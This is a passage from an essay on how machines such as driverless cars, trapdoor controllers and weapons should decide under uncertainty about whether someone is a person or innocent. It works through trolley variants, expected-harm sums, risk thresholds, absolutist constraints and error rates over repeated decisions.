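Aversion to risk can also have the opposite effect. Someone who most wants to avoid killing a workman for nothing will be less willing to divert the trolley when the error is shared, because the chance of killing him for nothing is then 70% rather than 17%. Telling a machine to be cautious therefore doesn't help it choose until someone decides which outcome it should most try to avoid.

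Some theories build in risk aversion by considering how an option's outcomes are spread out, rather than by changing the badness assigned to each outcome. These theories typically violate the sure-thing principle, which implies that if a machine ought to swerve whether the road ahead is wet or dry, it ought to swerve when it doesn't know which. A machine that violated the principle might fail to swerve only because it didn't know whether the road was wet, even though it should swerve in either case.

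### A probabilistic trolley

Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, makes the deaths uncertain. If the bystander does nothing, the five have a 90% chance of dying. If he intervenes, their chance of dying falls to 50%, but the one person has a 40% chance of dying. If the five live or die together, doing nothing leads to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 expected deaths, and intervening leads to 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 = 2.9.

These totals treat killing and letting die as equally bad. If killing counts k times as much as letting die, the total for intervening is 2.5 + 0.4k, which is below 4.5 when k is below 5. The limit is the same in Thomson's switch case, because intervening raises the five's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and the one's chance of death by the same amount. Someone who minimises expected harm will therefore give the same answer in both cases.

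Wei uses the case to argue against deciding without weighing probabilities. Anyone who forbids intervention whatever the probabilities has to ignore enormous changes in who is likely to live. Against a rule that forbids intervention only when the one person's risk of death exceeds 20%, Wei offers two cases. In the first, intervening raises the five's chance of survival from 10% to 20% and the one's risk of death from zero to 19%. In the second, it raises the five's chance from 1% to 99% and the one's risk from 19.9% to 20.01%. The rule allows the first intervention, which on average saves 0.5 lives and causes 0.19 deaths, but forbids the second, which on average saves 4.9 lives and causes 0.0011 deaths.

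A defender of thresholds could reply that the limit should apply to the risk an act adds. This version would allow the second intervention, which adds only 0.11 percentage points. But it would still forbid adding 21 points to one person's risk to save 4.9 lives, while allowing 19 points to save half a life. Someone who believes in constraints may accept the prohibition, since a constraint should hold even against large benefits, but the sharp change between 19 and 21 points still needs a justification.

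### Options the trolley case removes

The trolley has no brakes, the bystander has no time to investigate, and nobody else can take over. A car can usually slow down, which makes it less important to know what a shape is. Suppose braking hard on a motorway carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a driver behind, and hitting a pedestrian at full speed would certainly kill her. The car should then brake for any shape in its path with a p above 0.001. Objects flagged by the motorway detector described earlier have a p of about 9%, so the car should brake for them even though most are not people. Unflagged objects have a p of about 1 in 99,000, so the car should carry on. Driving more slowly to begin with makes a crash less likely to be fatal and gives the car more time to find out what is there.

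The value of information is the amount by which expected harm falls if the machine can learn something before it chooses. Take the five shapes with a shared error, a p of 0.3, a workman on the side track and a k of 1. If the machine has to choose now, its best option is to divert the trolley, which kills one person. Suppose a second look would reveal for certain what the shapes are. The machine would then divert the trolley, killing the workman, only if the shapes were people, which has a 30% chance. If they were jackets, it would leave the lever alone and nobody would die. The expected number of deaths therefore falls from 1 to 0.3, so the second look is worth 0.7 of a life.

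The trolley may pass the junction before the machine finishes looking again. If the chance of this is c, looking again leads to 0.3(1 − c) + 1.5c expected deaths, which is less than 1 as long as c is below about 58%. In this example, a second look can be worth taking even if it is more likely than not to come too late. Looking again is useless if no result could change the machine's choice. If there were only one shape on the main track and k were 2, for example, the machine would leave the lever alone even if the shape turned out to be a person.

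If the errors are independent, a look that identifies all five shapes saves only 0.17 of a life on average. There is an 83% chance that at least one of the shapes is a person, and in that case somebody dies whatever the machine does. So whether the errors are shared affects how long even a risk-neutral machine should look.

Handing over to a human is another way of looking again, so the same calculation applies. The human may be better at recognising a person in a bear costume, but has to notice the request, understand the scene and act in time. The operator in Tempe, for example, was looking at her phone. If c is high for a handover, the machine should brake while it asks for help.

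The trolley case reduces all this to one moment, which is why Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that it is the wrong model for driverless cars. She expected such cars to use a method called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car cannot observe the true state of the road, so it keeps a set of probabilities, which engineers call its belief. It chooses an action, receives new sensor readings, updates the belief and chooses again. A policy specifies which action to take for each belief, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward over the whole sequence, with later rewards usually counting for less. The car might ease off at 60 metres when p is 0.3 and brake hard at 40 metres when p has risen to 0.7. Easing off is worthwhile partly because it lets the car decide later whether to brake hard.

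Roff also doubts that engineers could teach a car to answer trolley problems. They would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of such cases and tell it which answers were right, and philosophers do not agree on the answers. She thinks engineers should instead examine the goals and trade-offs they give the system.

Roff's description of driving is more realistic than the trolley case, and her argument doesn't depend on which mathematical method a car uses. But a sequence of decisions can still end badly, as it did in Tempe, where by the time Uber's software predicted a collision, the car could no longer avoid it within the braking limit Uber had set. A reward function also has to include penalties for hitting a person and for braking when nobody is there, and engineers who choose those penalties are deciding how to weigh harms. Patrick Lin, whom Roff is answering, defends the trolley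 problem because it isolates questions such as whether the number of people harmed matters and whether killing is worse than letting die. Those questions remain when the decisions come in a sequence.

### The hunter and the deer

A hunter sees something brown move behind a bush. He thinks it is 95% likely to be a deer and 5% likely to be a person in a brown coat. He will shoot if he acts on the more likely possibility, but not if he minimises expected harm. The shot would be worth the risk only if losing the deer were at least one nineteenth as bad as killing a person.

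Most people would reach the same answer without a calculation. If the hunter lowers his gun, nobody gets hurt, so he does not need an exact value for p or any view about k. Tenenbaum (2017) describes a similar case in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*. Someone wants to shoot a terrorist's bodyguard but suspects that the person beside the terrorist may only be passing by, so he has to check before he shoots.

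Caution alone is not a sufficient guide when holding back is also dangerous. Tenenbaum imagines a truck driver who can take a short cut across farmland where children often run about, and whose cab is too high for him to see them. If he is only taking his wheat to market, he must go the long way round. Tenenbaum then supposes that the truck is carrying food to a town suffering a famine, where people may die if it arrives late. He thinks the driver still must not cross in the school holidays, when children are likely to be in the fields. But he thinks the driver must cross at harvest time, when adults strictly keep the children away, even though the driver cannot be certain that the fields are empty.

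A machine at the lever is in the same position as the truck driver with the food. If there are uncertain shapes on both tracks, the rule "Do not risk hitting something that may be a person" counts against both options. A machine that treats leaving the lever alone as the cautious choice is giving extra weight to killing, and someone should have to state how much. The hunter's answer applies to a driverless car whenever it can brake safely, which is much more common than having to choose between two groups of people.

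### Is exposing someone to risk a separate wrong?

Hansson has a deeper objection to adding up expected harms. He compares someone who throws a brick at a person from a high building with someone who throws a brick off the building without checking whether anyone is below, and thinks the moral difference between them is hard to express in terms of probabilities. Suppose the first thrower has terrible aim and the street is nearly empty, so that each has a 1% chance of killing somebody. The expected harm is then equal, but the first thrower's act still seems worse because he was trying to hit someone.

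Hansson argues that adding intentions and rights violations to the list of harms still leaves out the taking of the risk, because risk-taking is not a feature of any particular outcome. If a reckless driver passes a child without hitting her, she is unharmed, just as she would be if he had driven carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in orthodox expected utility theory, the value of an outcome cannot depend on how likely the other outcomes were. The theory therefore cannot easily account for the idea that the driver wronged the child by endangering her.

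Tenenbaum reaches a related conclusion from the idea that moral rules apply to kinds of act. On his view, killing someone, seriously endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are different kinds of act, rather than different amounts of a single wrong. He says he is such a bad shot that driving a passenger home might be more likely to kill them than firing a few shots at them from ten metres away, yet only the shooting would count as endangering them. He still thinks that imposing a risk is wrong because of its connection with the harm that would follow if things went badly, so it is not an entirely separate evil.

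Tenenbaum also finds it implausible that a tiny difference in risk could make a forbidden act permissible. If someone may not shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running into the line of fire, aiming a millimetre further away from the bystander should not make the shot acceptable. The expected-harm rule has such a boundary. With a workman on the side track and a k of 1, the machine leaves the lever alone when p is 0.199 and pulls it when p is 0.201. This seems less troubling than Tenenbaum suggests, since the machine has to switch somewhere, and near the boundary the two options have almost the same expected harm.

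Defenders of the sum can also point out that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Hansson proposes that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, but he accepts that other considerations must often override this right, because otherwise nobody could drive through a town. Whether they override it depends on how large the risk is and what is gained by imposing it. Hansson would also ask, as a matter of fairness, whether the people at risk share in the benefits. Tenenbaum allows people to impose trivial risks for small goods, but to endanger a life only for a very significant good. A machine can apply these rules only if someone specifies which values of p are trivial.

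Tenenbaum concedes that a complicated enough formula could reproduce the verdicts of the best theory of this kind, but denies that it would explain them. That is a fair objection to the formula as moral philosophy, but an engineer needs a machine that behaves rightly, and could add an extra penalty for endangering people without believing that the penalty explains why endangering them is wrong. Tenenbaum also remarks that the calculations are too demanding for people under pressure. This is less of a problem for a computer, although it still needs a source for its probabilities.

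The objection is strongest where a harmless option exists. The brick thrower could have looked down, and the hunter can lower his gun, so each can be blamed for taking the risk even if nobody dies. If a trolley is heading for one group of possible people and can only turn towards another, both options leave somebody in danger. Both are then wrong to some degree for a machine that is designed to count exposure to risk as a wrong, and it still has to compare how many people each option endangers and by how much.

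## Rules against killing when the victim's status is uncertain

A machine that minimises expected harm will accept any risk of killing an innocent person if enough lives depend on it. People who believe in constraints disagree, and some would forbid pushing the man off the footbridge even if five thousand people were on the track. They still have to decide what their rule requires when nobody knows whether the man is innocent.

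Suppose the machine controls a trapdoor in the footbridge instead of a lever. A man stands on the trapdoor, and his body would stop the trolley before it reached the five people on the track. The machine assigns a 92% probability to his having started the trolley to kill them. Most people think it is permissible to kill an attacker when nothing else will stop the attack. A rule against killing innocent people therefore protects this man only if he is innocent, and there is an 8% chance that he is.

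The probability of killing an innocent person can also account for doubt about whether something is a person. If a shape on the trapdoor has a 40% chance of being a person, and a person standing there would have a 20% chance of being innocent, opening the trapdoor has a 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% chance of killing an innocent person.

### Any risk, certainty or a threshold

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examines theories in which one moral reason outweighs any amount of a lesser good. An absolute ban on killing innocent people is an example, since no benefit could justify breaking it. Huemer finds three ways to apply such a ban to an act that might break it, and a serious problem with each.

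The strictest reading forbids any act with any chance of killing an innocent person. The machine must leave the trapdoor shut whether that chance is 8% or one in a billion. This reading would also forbid driving. An absolute duty to keep promises, read the same way, would make every act wrong, because any act might break a promise the person has forgotten making.

Under the most lenient reading, the ban applies only when an innocent person is certain to die. At any lower probability, the machine weighs the consequences, so it could drop a man who was 99.9% likely to be innocent to save enough people on the track. Because sensor readings never justify a probability of exactly 1, the machine would never have to obey the ban.

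The remaining reading uses the risk threshold, t. With t at 10%, the machine may open the trapdoor if the benefit is large enough, because the man has only an 8% chance of being innocent.

A threshold rule is closest to how people behave, but it is hard to justify a particular threshold, such as 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for choosing 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. It also suggests that different constraints may have different thresholds, each of which would need its own justification. The boundary is also sharp. In one of Wei's examples, a tiny increase in one person's risk is enough to forbid a rescue that would save almost five lives on average.

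### Why double effect does not remove the problem

Someone who favours the strictest reading could try to make it workable by limiting the ban to intentional killing, in line with the doctrine of double effect. People could then drive again, because a driver can be certain that he does not intend to hit a pedestrian even though he cannot be certain that he won't.

Huemer mentions one doubt about this, that people may have unconscious intentions. A defender can answer it by limiting the ban to conscious intentions. The more serious difficulty is that an agent can be sure what it intends without knowing whether its victim is innocent. The machine at the trapdoor intends the man's body to hit the track. Whether that would be the intentional killing of an innocent person depends on what he did earlier, so the narrower ban needs one of the same three readings.

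A defender could answer that the ban applies only if the victim's innocence is part of what the agent is aiming at. Huemer tests this on a standard example of what double effect forbids, a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot could plead that he was not aiming to kill innocent people, because the deaths would have frightened the enemy equally well if everyone in the city had turned out to be a soldier. If this plea succeeds, the doctrine permits terror bombing, and it also permits pushing the man off the footbridge, since a guilty man's body would stop the trolley too. To reject the plea, the defender has to say that the ban applies whenever the agent intends harm to people he has good reason to think innocent. He must then say how good the reason has to be, which raises the question of probability again.

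Double effect reduces the number of cases in which the problem arises. A car that swerves away from a crowd and towards an unclear shape does not need to hit the shape to avoid the crowd, so a ban on intentional killing would not apply, and the car could weigh the risk as drivers do. But the problem remains for a weapon or the trapdoor, where the machine needs to hit its target.

### Two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) uses an example of two skiers to show that risk thresholds have a problem besides arbitrariness. The skiers are heading down different parts of a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He believes he ought to kill deliberate attackers to save their victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others through no fault of their own.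 He cannot tell whether either skier knows about the people below, and whether one knows is independent of whether the other does.

Suppose the threshold t is 10% and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, each shot is below the threshold, so the marksman may take it. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6%, which leaves a 15.4% chance that at least one is innocent. That is above the threshold, so he may not shoot both, even though each shot is permitted on its own. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

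Two acts that are each permissible can be wrong together when one changes the effect of the other. Huemer describes a bomb disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off if she cuts both. The skiers are not connected in this way, because shooting one has no effect on the other's guilt or on his avalanche. The threshold therefore violates Huemer's principle that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not one does the other, it is permissible to do both.

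The marksman might judge each shot separately and fire twice. But suppose he can kill both skiers with one bullet. This single act has a 15.4% chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold forbids it. It is hard to believe that he is allowed to shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

He might instead count the risks he has already taken. After the first shot, he can stay within 10% overall only if the other skier has no more than about a 2.2% chance of being innocent. That skier's chance is 8%, so the marksman has to let the avalanche kill ten people, even though the evidence against both skiers is the same. It is also unclear whether he should count risks taken by other people. If he should, a stranger's earlier shot changes what he may do. If not, two marksmen may each shoot one skier, although neither may shoot both. Huemer makes these points about juries, where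 the difficulty is much worse because there are so many trials.

### A separate limit for each person

In 2008, the philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. They argued that constraints protect individuals. Each skier has a claim not to be shot if he is innocent, but the two skiers have no additional claim as a pair. Neither faces more than an 8% risk of being wronged, so the marksman may shoot both, regardless of how many bullets he uses.

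This solves the skiers case, but the agglomeration problem returns when the same person is at risk more than once. If two acts each have an independent 8% chance of wronging one man, each act is below the limit but the two together exceed it. Huemer accepts that such cases are less common and may seem less troubling. His main objection relies on an example he calls War Options. Joe, a soldier in a just war, has three tactics available, each of which would end the war and save many times more lives than it took. He can shoot the brother of the enemy leader, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building containing 500 people, who are either all innocent (a 10% chance) or all enemy combatants. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

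| Tactic | Risk that it wrongs any given person | Expected deaths of innocent people | With a limit of 10% per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the leader's brother | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 | Can be justified |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 | Can be justified |

If Joe had only the first and last of these tactics, he would have to destroy a city. Changing the limit does not help, because Huemer can change the numbers in the example to match.

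A defender could add a second rule, forbidding any act that is certain to kill an innocent person, whoever it turns out to be. This rule forbids firing the missile, but it would no longer apply if the missile had a 1% chance of failing to launch. Lowering the rule's limit from certainty to a 10% chance would cover the faulty missile, but it would also forbid the marksman from shooting both skiers, the result the separate limits were meant to avoid.

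Tenenbaum raises an objection with a case that doesn't involve war. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, and officials warn him that doing so will release a virus from his car. At any moment exactly one person in the world is not immune, and the virus spreads so fast that it will almost certainly find and kill someone. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far below the limit, yet he plainly must not drive. A defender of the limit can reply that an act below it still needs a good enough justification, and running shoes don't justify a near-certain death. That reply explains why he must not drive, but it relies on the expected death and not on the limit on each person's risk. Tenenbaum adds that once the virus kills someone, that particular person has a complaint, and the driver must have anticipated that someone would.

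### Finite weights and bounded benefits

Huemer would replace the absolute ban with a finite weight on killing and multiply it by the probability of killing an innocent person, as in the expected-harm rule. If the weight k is 1,000, an 8% risk counts as 80 deaths, so the machine would leave the trapdoor shut when five people are on the track.

Risks and benefits now add up in the ordinary way, so the agglomeration problem disappears. If k is 100, shooting one skier counts as a harm of 8 and a benefit of 10, and shooting both counts as a harm of 16 and a benefit of 20. But this rule also permits the marksman to kill someone who is certainly innocent in order to save more than 100 people. Huemer doubts that any evidence favors an absolute ban over a very strong one like this.

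An absolute ban on killing can, however, be combined with expected utility. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory, and Black (2020) made a similar proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives is worth at most 100 units, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. No rescue can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough rescue can justify an 8% risk of doing so, which is an expected loss of only 80 units. The highest risk that any rescue could justify is 100/1,000, or 10%. A stricter constraint assigns a larger loss to killing. If the loss were 10,000, the limit would be 1%.

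To apply this to the trapdoor, the machine needs a formula for how the value of a rescue approaches its maximum. Suppose that saving n people is worth 100n/(n + 1) units. Saving one person is then worth 50, saving five is worth 83.3 and saving ten is worth 90.9. At an 8% risk, the machine opens the trapdoor, because saving the five is worth slightly more than 80. At 9% it would open it only if at least ten people were on the track, and at 10% it would not open it for any number. The limit on risk now follows from two numbers instead of being an arbitrary extra rule, although someone still has to choose those numbers.

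With the same figures, shooting one skier has 90.9 units in its favour and 80 against, so the marksman may do it. Shooting both has 95.2 in its favour, the value of saving twenty people, and 160 against, so he may shoot only one. This answer is consistent and, unlike the simple threshold's, is the same for one bullet as for two. But saving the second group of ten is worth only 4.3 units because he has already saved the first, and the second group's members could fairly ask why their lives count for less.

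Valuing each group separately would answer their objection. The two rescues would then be worth 181.8, and he could shoot both skiers. But twelve separate groups of ten would be worth 1,091, which would outweigh a certain killing, so the ban would no longer be absolute. With this method, it seems that either later rescues must add very little value or enough of them can justify murder.

Bounded values also make a machine extremely cautious when many lives are at stake, as the encyclopedia points out. Under the formula above, saving 1,000 people is worth 99.9 units and saving a million is worth only about 0.1 more, so the machine would choose to save 1,000 people for certain over a 99.8% chance of saving a million.

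A more direct way to make killing outrank everything else is for the machine to compare the chances of killing an innocent person first, and use the number of lives saved only to break ties. It would then minimise the chance of killing no matter how many lives it could otherwise save, which is the same drawback that the strictest reading of the ban has. According to the encyclopedia, Lee-Stronach tried in 2018 to avoid this by combining the ranking with a policy of neglecting small probabilities. That policy brings back a threshold, although a much lower one.

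### A threshold of one half

None of these proposals derives a threshold from anything more basic. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive one using a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose someone can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and a ticket that pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket turns out worse if the coin lands heads. But both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket has a chance of paying $2, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the heads ticket.

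Tarsney applies this to a man who has a ticket for a big match but dimly remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If he promised, he has an absolute duty to help, and he treats keeping the promise as better than any enjoyment and breaking it as worse than any boredom. If he did not promise, the match is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. With exactly a 50% chance that he promised, the two options compare as follows.

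| Chance of doing at least as well as | Painting | Going to the match |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting when he made no promise | 100% | 50% |
| Watching when he made no promise | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting does at least as well as the match in every row and better in some, so he ought to paint. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, the third row becomes 49% for painting and 51% for the match, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold of one half follows from the argument, without anyone having to choose it. It can change if the man is also unsure how much he would enjoy himself, and it falls to 40% in a version where his team may lose.

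In the trapdoor case, a threshold of one half is very lenient because it would not rule out dropping a man with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney concedes that this is hard to accept for the most serious constraints, since no judge should ignore a 49% chance that a defendant did nothing wrong. He presents one half as a minimum and leaves room for stricter principles, which would need another justification. He also claims that adding general uncertainty about how good each option is can push the threshold arbitrarily close to zero.

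The simple argument also requires obeying the rule to be supremely good, as well as breaking it to be supremely bad. That may suit promises, but it is less natural to think that leaving an innocent man on a trapdoor is a great moral achievement, better than rescuing any number of people from an attacker. If leaving him there is merely acceptable, opening the trapdoor has the better chance of the best outcome whenever the man might be guilty. Leaving it shut then never dominates, so the argument gives no threshold.

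Tarsney judges each choice in the skiers case separately and bases the moral status of a combination of choices on the status of each one. In his view, a marksman who kills both skiers with one bullet has still made two choices, because he could have spared either of them. He compares this with a device that has four buttons. One sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, another steals $1,000 from a large company for charity, a third does both and the last does neither. Someone who presses the third button decides two moral questions with one movement.

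This fails if the marksman's only options are to kill both skiers with one bullet or spare both. He then has a single choice with a 15.4% risk, which a 10% threshold forbids. He may kill both only if he could also have killed just one, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. Similarly, a machine would be allowed to drop two suspects through trapdoors with separate controls, but not through trapdoors wired to the same switch.

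Tarsney argues, in a series of small steps, that anyone with an absolute ban has to accept something at least this odd. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people in different places may each do the same, with different possible victims. If they may, it seems that one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or a thousand times at once, or by pressing one button that carries out a thousand separate decisions. If so, it seems that the person may also press the button as a single decision. Next, suppose the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are sure to die, and then that the person pressing the button knows their names. If each step holds, it is permissible to kill ten known innocent people for certain in order to save 10,000, and the ban is not absolute.

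Tarsney suggests, in his treatment of the marksman, that a believer in the ban should reject the step from a thousand decisions to one. Someone who counts each killing as 100 deaths can accept the entire chain, because ten killings then count as 1,000 deaths against 10,000 lives saved. It is uncertain how many philosophers need to worry about the chain. Tarsney quotes Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's remark that hardly any secular philosopher now considers constraints absolute, but he thinks Huemer has collected a credible list of those who do.

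### Acting only on knowledge

Tenenbaum, who rejects multiplying duties by probabilities, tries to avoid a numerical threshold. He considers a rule that permits killing a guilty attacker in self-defence and absolutely forbids all other killing. The permission applies only when the agent knows that the person is a guilty attacker. Someone who is 92% sure does not know this, so the machine must leave the trapdoor shut. If the rule extends to defending others, the marksman must spare both skiers, and the problem of agglomeration does not arise because the rule does not involve adding up probabilities.

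The rule also explains why an agent should look for more evidence. Tenenbaum compares it with a duty not to serve meat to a vegetarian guest. Learning that a guest has always lived in Texas makes it likely that she eats meat, but it does not settle the question, so a considerate host asks her. Once she has answered, asking her friends too would waste time. On this view, the machine should keep investigating until it knows what the man did, rather than until further checking is no longer worth the delay.

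It may seem that the amount of evidence required must depend on the stakes, and therefore on some calculation. Tenenbaum describes a man who charges children to pet his llama, which he knows does not spit. The man then learns that one child has an allergy so severe that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life. He should not let her near the llama, although it is as well behaved as before. According to Tenenbaum, this is because he no longer knows it won't spit, since higher stakes can undermine knowledge. This claim is disputed, and anyone who rejects it will think that the small probability of spitting mattered all along.

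A problem like the agglomeration problem also arises here. A soldier might know, each time he fires, that his target is a guilty attacker. But he also knows that he will probably make a mistake if the war is long enough, so he does not know that all his victims will be guilty, which raises the question of whether he should go to war. Tenenbaum answers that a series of acts can be a distinct kind of act with its own moral status. He imagines someone who occasionally takes his dog in the office lift, knowing that one unidentified colleague has a dangerous allergy to dogs. Harm would occur only if the lift broke down with all three inside, so the risk of each trip is trivial. If he becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, each trip is as safe as before, but he is now seriously endangering his colleague.

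He therefore accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even though each act in it would be permissible, and denies that this is a defect. People reason the same way about their own safety when they cycle to a concert once but decide against cycling to work for ten years. But splitting up a risk does not always make it more acceptable. Loading four bullets into a six-chamber revolver and firing once at someone is about as dangerous as firing six revolvers at them with one bullet in each (67% in both cases), and both are attempts to kill that person. Tenenbaum thinks a series differs morally from a single act only when it has a different purpose, as running a court system differs from convicting one defendant. This distinction seems sensible, but he gives no test precise enough for a programmer to use.

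The larger difficulty is determining when a machine knows something. If it has only a confidence score, somebody has to decide how high a score counts as knowledge, which amounts to setting a threshold. Tenenbaum doubts that confidence is what separates knowing from not knowing. An engineer who agreed could require particular checks, such as whether the machine saw the man release the brake, no matter how high its score was. The checks would still fail sometimes, and the engineer would have to decide which failures to tolerate, which is again a question about risk.

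### A logic program for uncertain trolley cases

*Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, a 2012 paper by Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, implements several of these ideas in a logic program, a set of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. The program treats each available decision as a hypothesis and works out its consequences. It can discard decisions that break a fixed constraint, such as a ban on intentional killing, and it ranks the rest by preference. A second system supplies the probabilities.

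In their version of the switch case, the five people may escape by helping each other off the track. Each has a 60% chance of getting help. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help still has a 40% chance of dying, so each person's risk of death is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%. The man on the side track will certainly die if the bystander throws the switch, but the program classifies his death as an unintended killing, so double effect does not rule out throwing the switch.

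The program then multiplies five deaths by the probability that all five people die, which is 0.64 to the fifth power, or 0.107. The result, about 0.54, is less than one, so the program recommends doing nothing. If the risk of death for someone with help rises from 40% to 60%, the probability that all five die becomes 0.254, and the program recommends throwing the switch. Han and colleagues use this example to argue that moral decisions should change with the level of uncertainty.

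The calculation leaves out every outcome in which one, two, three or four people die. With a 64% risk each, the expected death toll is 3.2, so a machine minimising expected harm would throw the switch for any k below 3.2. Someone could defend doing nothing by giving killing a higher weight, but the program has no such weight and reaches its answer by ignoring those outcomes.

In Han and colleagues' footbridge case, a man called Ian can push someone off the bridge in the hope that he will survive the fall and turn the trolley with a switch beside the track. The code for this case ranks the options by expected utility alone, counting five deaths as −5 and revenge by the pushed man on Ian as −10. If the five are otherwise certain to die, the pushed man is certain to survive and save them, and the chance of revenge is 60%, pushing scores −6 and watching scores −5. By this ranking, Ian should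 let five people die to avoid a likely revenge attack. Han and colleagues comment that the decision maker's own safety comes before the other factors here. That priority results from the values they entered, which shows how much a programmer can decide by choosing a single number.

Han and colleagues also discuss intention when the outcome is uncertain. In Thomson's loop case, the man on the side track might notice the trolley and jump clear. They argue that turning the trolley would still be an attempt to use him, because the agent must be hoping that his body will slow it down. This supports the idea that an agent's aim can be clear when the result is not, but it doesn't help the agent find out whether the man is innocent.

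Another of their examples comes closer to that question. A man is dead on the track, Ian was on the bridge, and nobody saw what happened. The program estimates the probability that Ian pushed him deliberately. It convicts above 0.95, acquits below 0.6 and gives no verdict in between. If Ian was running and the bridge was slippery, the probability is 0.05 and the program acquits him. If he was not running and the bridge was dry, the probability is 0.97 and the program convicts him. If the court knows only that the bridge was dry, the probability is about 0.8, and the program gives no verdict without more evidence.

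With the same cut-offs, a machine that assigned a 92% probability to the man on the trapdoor having set the trolley going would return no verdict. A court can adjourn or release the defendant while it looks for witnesses, but the trolley keeps moving. Returning no verdict therefore has the same effect as choosing to leave the trapdoor shut, and the engineers would have to decide beforehand whether that is the right default.

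## Acting on a definition that is right most of the time

Han and colleagues' logic program returns a guilty verdict for a man whose probability of guilt is 0.97. If a court relied on the program for a thousand defendants with that score, and the scores were calibrated, the court would convict about thirty innocent people without knowing which ones. A bystander at a lever chooses once and may be lucky, but a machine applies its rule repeatedly, so it will almost certainly make mistakes, and the people who approve the rule know this beforehand.

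Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Over 100,000 decisions, it will make about 1,000 errors, and the total will fall between roughly 940 and 1,060 about 95% of the time. Over 500 decisions, the chance of at least one error is 99.3%, since the chance of getting all 500 right is 0.99 to the 500th power, or 0.7%. To reduce the chance of any error in 500 decisions to 1%, the machine would need an error rate of about 1 in 50,000.

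When errors share a cause, a perfect record is more likely, but the machine is no safer. If a camera fault has a 1% chance of making all 500 decisions wrong at once, the expected number of errors is five, the same as if each decision had an independent 1% chance of being wrong.

The number of decisions matters as much as the error rate. If analysts review 100 cases a year and get ten wrong, a machine that reviews 10,000 and gets 2% wrong has one fifth of their error rate but makes twenty times as many errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on what would have happened in the other 9,900 cases without the machine. A driverless car mostly makes trips that a human driver would otherwise have made, so a lower error rate means fewer deaths, but a machine that finds people to attack may lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

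### Courts convict innocent people

Criminal courts are a familiar example of an institution that harms people on fallible evidence. Huemer uses them to argue against the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. A court that had to be certain of guilt could never convict anybody, so any working court must convict on less. Over many trials it will almost certainly punish some innocent people, and the people who set it up know this. If Anscombe's prohibition applies to the system as well as to each verdict, it therefore rules out having criminal courts at all.

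The ban still fails if the risk threshold applies to the whole series of trials. Huemer imagines a cautious policy of convicting only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. With t at 10%, that is 1 in 10,000. If every convicted defendant's chance of innocence were right at that limit, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 10% after about 1,050 convictions, and the courts would have to close. Counting each juror's risks separately is no better. Suppose a juror may run a total risk of 5%. Someone who has already helped to convict a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence must now be about 99% sure of guilt, while a first-time juror in the same trial needs to be only 95% sure.

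Anscombe's defenders can answer that she forbade punishing a particular person known to be innocent, which nobody in an honest court does. The same reasoning that justifies the courts would also justify a weapon that never fires at anyone it has labelled a civilian, however many civilians it labels as soldiers. If the courts are acceptable and such a weapon is not, it must be because of some other difference between them.

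One candidate is the criminal standard of proof. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Courts also hear the defendant before they decide, and a higher court can review their reasons. If new evidence emerges, the state can release a prisoner and pay compensation. The same courts also protect the people who risk a wrongful conviction.

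Designers can make a machine that kills meet a court's standard of proof by setting the cut-off as high as they like, but the person it kills cannot appeal or be released. The death penalty has the same defect, and many people oppose it for that reason even when they accept prisons. Corrections made after a death can only help others, as when Uber changed its software after the crash in Tempe. Any review meant to help the person at risk has to happen before the machine acts.

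Driverless cars differ from weapons in that the people they endanger may also benefit from them, either by riding in one or by being safer because human drivers have left the road. A civilian living among an army's enemies gets no protection from that army in return for the risk. As supporters of more precise weapons would say, she does benefit when a precise strike replaces an artillery barrage, but she doesn't when it is an additional strike.

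### Who bears the errors

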